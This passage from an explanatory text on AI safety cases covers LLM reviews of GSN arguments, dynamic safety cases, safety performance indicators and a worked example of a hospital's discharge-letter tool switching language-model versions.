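Lee and colleagues also want software that checks whether a safety case is complete and consistent. A language model could go further and criticise the argument. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested four models on this task. (Several of them work at York University in Toronto, which has no connection with the University of York.)

The models reviewed four published cases in GSN, including one for a pump that delivers pain relief. Each review used one of four criteria: whether the argument is understandable, follows the rules of GSN, is complete and unambiguous, or withstands criticism. With three kinds of prompt and five repetitions, the models produced 960 reviews.

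Yu and colleagues could not measure accuracy in the usual way, as the share of real faults that a model finds or the share of its complaints that are correct. That would require safety cases with a known list of faults, and no public set exists. Instead, one of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the averages for the most detailed kind of prompt, which included an example of a finished review:

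| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

All four models wrote detailed reviews that were far more informative than useful. The models also scored each safety case, but their scores hardly agreed. Agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A company could therefore get a better or worse verdict by choosing a different model.

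Some of the mistakes were basic. The pump's safety case had two goals labelled G3. Only one lacked support, but Gemini reported that both lacked evidence. The models usually found at least half of the duplicate labels, whereas a short conventional program would find all of them every time.

The better reviews raised real questions. In the safety case for part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, the same test logs were cited as evidence for one claim about design and another about operation. DeepSeek-R1's review flagged that the logs might not cover both. This is a useful undercutting defeater (a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim), and an engineer could resolve it by checking the logs.

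All four models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. But a newer model would still need a test with known faults before anyone could rely on it, and the hidden-hazard experiment would provide one. Without such a test, authors might revise a case until the model flags no more problems, which would improve the wording without making the system safer.

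The Nimrod case suggests how to divide the work among conventional software, language models and people. Conventional software could have counted the hazards that BAE Systems had left open and blocked sign-off of the safety case. A language model might have generated a request for proof that the fire suppression system existed or, with access to the maintenance records, compared them with the estimated leak rate. A person would still have had to inspect the aircraft.

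## Keeping a safety case valid as the system changes

Inspecting the Nimrod would have shown whether its safety case was accurate that day, but not whether it would still be accurate a year later. A system or its surroundings can change in ways that make a safety case wrong without anyone editing it. For AI systems, these are some common changes and the part of a BIG safety case that each affects first:

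| Change | Example | Module affected first |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | A supermarket retrains its delivery robots' camera model | Purpose-specific model: the test results describe the old model |
| Supplier's new version | The language model behind a shopping assistant changes | General-purpose model: so do the evaluations |
| New users | People with dementia start to use a dressing robot | System: the operating context has changed |
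| Drift in the data | A hospital's patients become older and sicker | Purpose-specific model: the data no longer match the context |
| Incident | A robot forces a wheelchair user into the road | System: the list of hazardous scenarios has a gap |
| Changed law | A new law restricts filming in people's homes | Ethics: a limit that seemed tolerable may not be |

Most changes then require revisions to other modules. If the dressing robot is to be used with people with dementia, for example, its ethics argument also has to be revised, because they may not understand what they are consenting to.

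A team knows when it retrains its own model and can plan for it. But data can drift without anyone intending it, and a supplier may update a model without telling its customers. The team will notice these changes only if it measures something they affect.

### Dynamic safety cases

Habli and colleagues recommend updating a BIG safety case regularly, which would make it a dynamic safety case. Denney, Habli and Pai introduced that idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), with an aviation example. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney blames some criticism of safety cases on a perception that "you get it approved and then forget about it".

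The method is a cycle of four steps, which Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, calls identify, monitor, analyse and respond. For the supermarket's delivery robots, with invented figures, the steps might be:

1. Identify a claim that could become false, such as "the robots stop for pedestrians in good time".
2. Monitor something related to it, such as how often a robot stops within half a metre of a person.
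3. Analyse the results. If there are more than five such stops per 1,000 kilometres, engineers look for the cause.
4. Respond by changing the robots, the streets they use or the safety case.

The last step needs a person with the authority to act. In *ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems, software rechecks selected parts of the safety case while the system runs. The software reports whether those parts are still valid but never takes control of the system. The supermarket would therefore have to name someone who can slow down or withdraw the fleet at any hour, even if that means customers don't get their groceries.

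*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional approach, under which engineers should not update arguments often. If an argument needs changing once the system is in service, it was invalid to begin with. That is too strict for AI, because an argument about a supplier's model can be sound until the supplier replaces the model. It is still a useful warning, since a team that keeps rewriting its argument to fit the latest measurements may be making excuses for a system it should fix.

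### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, requires teams to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, a team could measure the number of closed lanes entered per 10,000 closures passed and attach it to the claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is an ordinary performance figure, because it is not attached to a particular claim and has no threshold for when to stop.

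If the measurement crosses the threshold, the team has to treat the claim as false. But *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that the claim can also be false when the measurement hasn't crossed the threshold. For example, the cars might enter closed lanes without anyone recording it.

Lagging indicators count harm and other events that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for instance by counting how often a backup system has to step in unexpectedly. Under UL 4600, teams cannot rely on lagging indicators alone. Depending on the risk, the response can range from lowering the speed limit to grounding the whole fleet.

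Ratiu and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in their own argument. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and a warning may come too late to act on. They proposed extra indicators to check the first set, such as a count of losses that occurred without any warning from the lower levels of the argument. This count would reveal that the warnings were inadequate, but only after a loss.

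Indicators can also reveal practical drift, in which staff gradually relax safety measures to get more work done and nothing bad happens for a while. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a safeguard switches the network off if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line.

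The safeguard works in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, so that the aircraft clears the runway sooner. In the next 10 taxi runs, the safeguard fails four times by the original standard. Counting the other six as successes lowers the estimated success rate to (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10), or 71%. The runway markings also seem to be obscured more often than expected. Together, these changes raise the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi runs.

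The official risk category is still "low", so anyone who looked only at the category would see no change. If the operator then delays emergency braking as well, the estimate rises to 24 per 100,000, 15 times the original figure, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai insist that engineers keep counting failures by the original standard, because relaxing the standard would otherwise remove the failures from the count.

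The example also shows how hard it is to set a good threshold. Denney and Pai allow at most two failures in 10 runs, but a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of sets of 10, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The new estimate is probably too optimistic. Denney and Pai assume that the markings were obscured in only four of the 10 runs. If the safeguard was needed only in those four, it failed every time, and the estimate should be 24 ÷ 36, or 67%.

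### When a hospital's language model changes

Once a team knows about a change, it has to work out what the change affects, which engineers call change impact analysis. According to *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires engineers to determine which software modules a modification affects and which safety activities to repeat. In a GSN argument, engineers can start with the evidence that the change affects directly and follow the arrows up to the claims that depend on it.

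The following example is invented. A hospital uses a tool that drafts discharge letters to patients' family doctors. The main hazard is a letter that leaves out a change to the patient's medication, because the family doctor might then continue a drug that the hospital stopped. A hospital doctor checks and signs each letter. A conventional program also checks that the letter names every drug in the pharmacy record, but it can't detect whether the letter describes a drug as stopped. The supplier of the underlying language model announces that it will replace version 4 with version 5 in 90 days.

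| Module | Now doubtful | Can stay | Needs new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Evaluations and audits of version 4 | Definition of unacceptable outcomes | The same evidence for version 5 |
| Purpose-specific model | Test results, and instructions written to suit version 4 | Safety requirements and test records | Run every test again |
| System | Claim that doctors catch most omissions | Operating context, and the drug-name program if the letter's format is the same | New trial with doctors, short hazard review |
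| Ethics | Claim that letters are equally reliable for all groups of patients | List of affected groups | Compare errors by group, check where the supplier processes data |

Some confidence arguments become doubtful too. The people who listed the hazards had seen only version 4's letters, so they may have missed mistakes that only version 5 makes. The hospital sent its test records to the supplier when it tested version 4, so it also has to ask whether the supplier used them to train version 5. If the supplier did, good results on those records would mean very little.

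The tool's maker tests both versions on 4,000 medicine changes from old records. Version 4 leaves out 20 and version 5 leaves out 10. In the trial with doctors, however, the doctors catch 80% of version 4's omissions but only 50% of version 5's. Version 4 tends to leave obvious gaps, while version 5's text reads smoothly despite them. After the doctors' checks, 4 of version 4's omissions would remain and 5 of version 5's. The whole system gets slightly worse even though the model improves, and the hospital would not have discovered this by retesting the model alone.

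The maker responds by listing the medicine changes beside the letter and asking the doctor to confirm each one. In a second trial, omissions in signed letters fall to 1 in 1,000 changes, the same rate as with version 4.

The supplier decides when version 4 ends, but it cannot decide whether version 5 is safe for discharge letters. The tool's maker decides whether to offer the new version. The hospital's clinical safety officer reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the medical director decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the evidence isn't ready after 90 days, doctors write the letters themselves, so the hospital needs enough staff for that.

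After the switch, pharmacists check signed letters containing 600 medicine changes each week. If they find more than two omissions, the clinical safety officer suspends the tool. At an omission rate of 1 in 1,000, this would cause a false alarm about once every 43 weeks. If the rate tripled, the check would have only a 27% chance of detecting the problem in any given week and would take nearly four weeks on average. A larger sample would detect it sooner but take more of the pharmacists' time.

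The hospital could also use the number of corrections doctors make as a leading indicator. A fall in corrections could mean the drafts have improved or doctors have stopped reading them carefully, so someone would have to check a sample of drafts to find out which.

### How teams maintain safety cases in practice

Few teams seem to have good tools for keeping safety cases up to date. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020, which described 26 methods for automating this maintenance. Engineers in industry were still updating safety cases by hand, which the paper calls error-prone and expensive.

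Most of the methods flagged more of the safety case than a change had affected. Fifteen of the 26 found only the parts a change affected directly, not its effects on the rest of the argument. Nine gave no guidance on how to update the case, and only two included an attempt to measure how much a change mattered.

No method could handle a change in an assumption about the operating context, so engineers had to recheck by hand everything that depended on that assumption. This is the most serious gap for AI, because new users and drifting data are changes of this kind.

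Few firm figures exist for the cost of updating a safety case. Cârlan and colleagues cite an estimate that changing one line of aircraft software costs about $1 million and takes a year. That estimate comes from a software security company's website and covers the whole change, so it is weak evidence of what updating the safety case costs.

Interviews with practitioners produced similar findings. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people, who rated managing change as their second biggest challenge, after the size of safety cases. Seven recommended starting a safety case early and updating it often, but the participants also said there was no effective way to manage changes. In *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), most participants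 named traceability and change analysis among their main challenges.

Many teams may not be trying to keep a live safety case. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 of 19 participants had experience with structured notations such as GSN, but only six said that having a "live" model was a reason to prepare a case. The sample is small, and the participants already use the method, so practice elsewhere could well be worse.

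Dynamic safety cases are also still rare in practice, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people.

### Safety cases that software can read

Keeping a safety case valid is difficult partly because software usually reads a GSN diagram only as a picture, so it can't tell which claims depend on a particular assumption. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) provides the GSN standard in a format that software can search, along with 58 logical rules.

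When someone marks an assumption as invalid, the software also marks every claim made under it as invalid, which helps with the gap that Cârlan and colleagues found. It does not automatically restore the claims if the assumption becomes valid again, which is sensible because other things may have changed in the meantime. The rule only helps once someone notices that the assumption has failed.

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues demonstrate the software on an argument that a large language model can resist malicious prompts. An engineer can search for claims affected by a defeater about jailbreaks, claims that refer to a particular GPT model, or evidence more than 180 days old. The hospital could search in the same way for everything that refers to version 4.

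The team wrote 15 of these questions as working searches and checked that the rules did not contradict one another. This is good evidence that the software does what its designers intended, but it doesn't show that engineers who use it save time or overlook fewer effects. The software doesn't check whether a claim's wording makes sense.

Yan and colleagues generate evidence automatically. An engineer writes each requirement using a template. Software then translates it into mathematical form, checks it against a model of the robot's control software, and puts the result into the safety case. They tried this on four robots: one that delivers mail, one that spray paints, one that works underwater and one that unscrews laptop screens.

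The mail robot serves eight offices and has a battery that lasts 20 moves. One requirement is that its chance of running out of power at any particular office is below 50%. The software confirmed this for all eight offices, taking 40 to 44 seconds for each, and replaced a placeholder in the GSN argument with the result. Automation can keep this evidence up to date, but the requirement itself is weak. A robot with a 12.5% chance of running out at each of the eight offices would meet it, even though it would be certain to run out at one of them.

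The method saves little time at first. An engineer needs 5 to 10 minutes to put a requirement into the template, which saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing it in mathematical form and another 1 or 2 minutes of updating the safety case. It saves more time later, because if the robot's software changes but its requirements don't, the checks and the update need no further manual work. Yan and colleagues used small examples and have not yet tried the method on an industrial system.

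*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) applies a similar idea to automated driving. When a requirement changes, software identifies the part of the safety case that depends on it and updates only that part. The hospital has no comparable mathematical model of its language model, but it could have software rerun the test on 4,000 medicine changes and record the result.

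### The cost of frequent updates

Dividing a safety case into modules should limit the work after each change. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines modules with dynamic safety cases for this reason. How much work this saves depends on how well the team has recorded what each module needs from the others. In the hospital, the drug-name program works only if letters use the same drug names as the pharmacy record. If the safety case states this condition, an engineer can check it for version 5 in an afternoon. Otherwise, the team has to retest the program or use it without knowing whether it still works.

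Some of these conditions are hard to foresee. The doctors' success with version 4 depended on its omissions being obvious, but nobody would have listed that as a requirement. A team should therefore retest the whole system after a major change, even if every stated condition still holds.

Frequent updates also make independent review harder. If a review takes six weeks and the supplier releases a new version every four, the reviewer can never catch up. Lee and colleagues propose three connected tools. One updates the safety case after each round of tests, another helps an assurance body check that the case is complete and consistent, and the third is a registry that stores approved versions so that auditors can trace what changed. These could save a lot of clerical work, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether the argument is sound. After approving 20 routine updates, a reviewer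 might sign the next one without reading it, much as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod reports.

A better approach is to agree in advance which changes need a full review, just as a national authority can approve a crewless ship's operating limits instead of every voyage. New test results within agreed limits might only need to be recorded, while a new language model would need a full review. The hospital should classify changes by which claims they affect, not by the supplier's version numbers, because a "minor" update can greatly change a model's behaviour.

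The hospital could also negotiate a contract that keeps each version available for a year, so that it can skip some releases. But an old version keeps its known faults, including security flaws. While an urgent fix is under review, the hospital could limit the tool to patients whose medicines have not changed.
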